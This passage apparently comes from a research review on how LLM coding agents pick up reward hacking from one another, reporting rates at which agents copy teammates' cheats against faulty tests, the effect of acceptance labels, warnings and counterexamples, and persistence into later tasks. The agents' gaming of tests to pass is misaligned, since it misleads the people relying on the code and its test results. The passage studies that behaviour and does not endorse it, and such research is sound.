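The curves rise fast and level off. For GPT-4.1, the first cheat added 4.1 to the log-odds and the next two together added only 0.9. For Terra, the figures were 1.9 and 0.4. Bigelow and colleagues' formula can fit both models only if α is about 0.8, which means repetition adds very little. This looks like the delta rule, but a simpler explanation is that one example is enough to show an agent how to pass the test, and a second adds no new method.

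Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may be less resistant. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Why agents copy rejected cheats

Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop agents from copying it. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that was marked in the record as rejected from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

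This is awkward for a learner driven by outcomes. If cheating is the cue and acceptance is the outcome, a rejected cheat gives the learner no reason to expect that cheating will pay. Imitation, which resembles a contiguity rule, predicts that seeing a cheat makes cheating more likely whatever happens to the cheater. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern when Qwen copied its own low-scoring programs. Vaid's networks of 256 agents also fit imitation, because nothing in them was marked as accepted. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. (On a second problem in the same networks, nobody cheated, so the spread depends on the task.)

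Imitation alone can't explain the results either. The odds that an agent copied a cheat were about 22 times higher when the record marked the cheat as accepted than when it marked the same cheat as rejected or reversed, or left it unmarked. Agents also learned from honest failures. With no cheat to imitate, 14% cheated when the record showed that six teammates had submitted honest code and failed, compared with none when the record was empty.

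The rejected cheats are also weaker evidence against learning from outcomes than they seem. Agents could run the visible tests themselves, so an agent that tried the rejected method would see it pass, and that success might influence it more than a label in the record. The reviewer experiment's rate of 34% is hard to interpret alone, because the rate without any cheat in view ranged from near zero to 44%, depending on the instructions.

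Vaid suggests two explanations, that acceptance acts as permission and that the record supplies a method. The large effect of the label gives some support to the permission explanation. The method explanation also has some support, since a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

Honest solutions always failed in these experiments. Hu and colleagues tested a setting where they could pass, in which an agent combined several teammates' solutions into a final one. Cheating in the final code was close to zero when an honest solution had also passed. Honest examples may therefore prevent cheating mainly when they show another way to succeed.

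### Warnings and counterexamples

An honest agent in Vaid's teams could also object to the cheating. When it left a note in the record saying that it had given up and why, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. A warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule worked much better. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record had already marked it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second to 2.

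The effect of an accepted cheat could outlast the task. When given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. As with user corrections, most of the effect depended on the earlier text staying in the prompt.

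Counterexamples may therefore suppress a behaviour without removing it, as extinction does in animals. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed grid and ring sequences equally, they found both patterns in separate parts of Llama's internal state, so evidence for one had not erased the other. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that safety training made unwanted behaviour less likely at first but did not stop a model from relearning it from examples.

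A short prompt with 20 swapped labels, then 20 correct ones, then one more swapped label could test this for counterexamples. The comparison prompt would replace the first 20 with unrelated text. Under the delta rule, the expectation of a swapped label ends at 0.30 in both prompts. For the Bayesian learner, the swapped and correct examples cancel out, so the probability ends below 1% in both. A learner that had stored the first 20 examples as a separate situation could recognise it from a single line, and would return to swapped labels much more readily in the first prompt.
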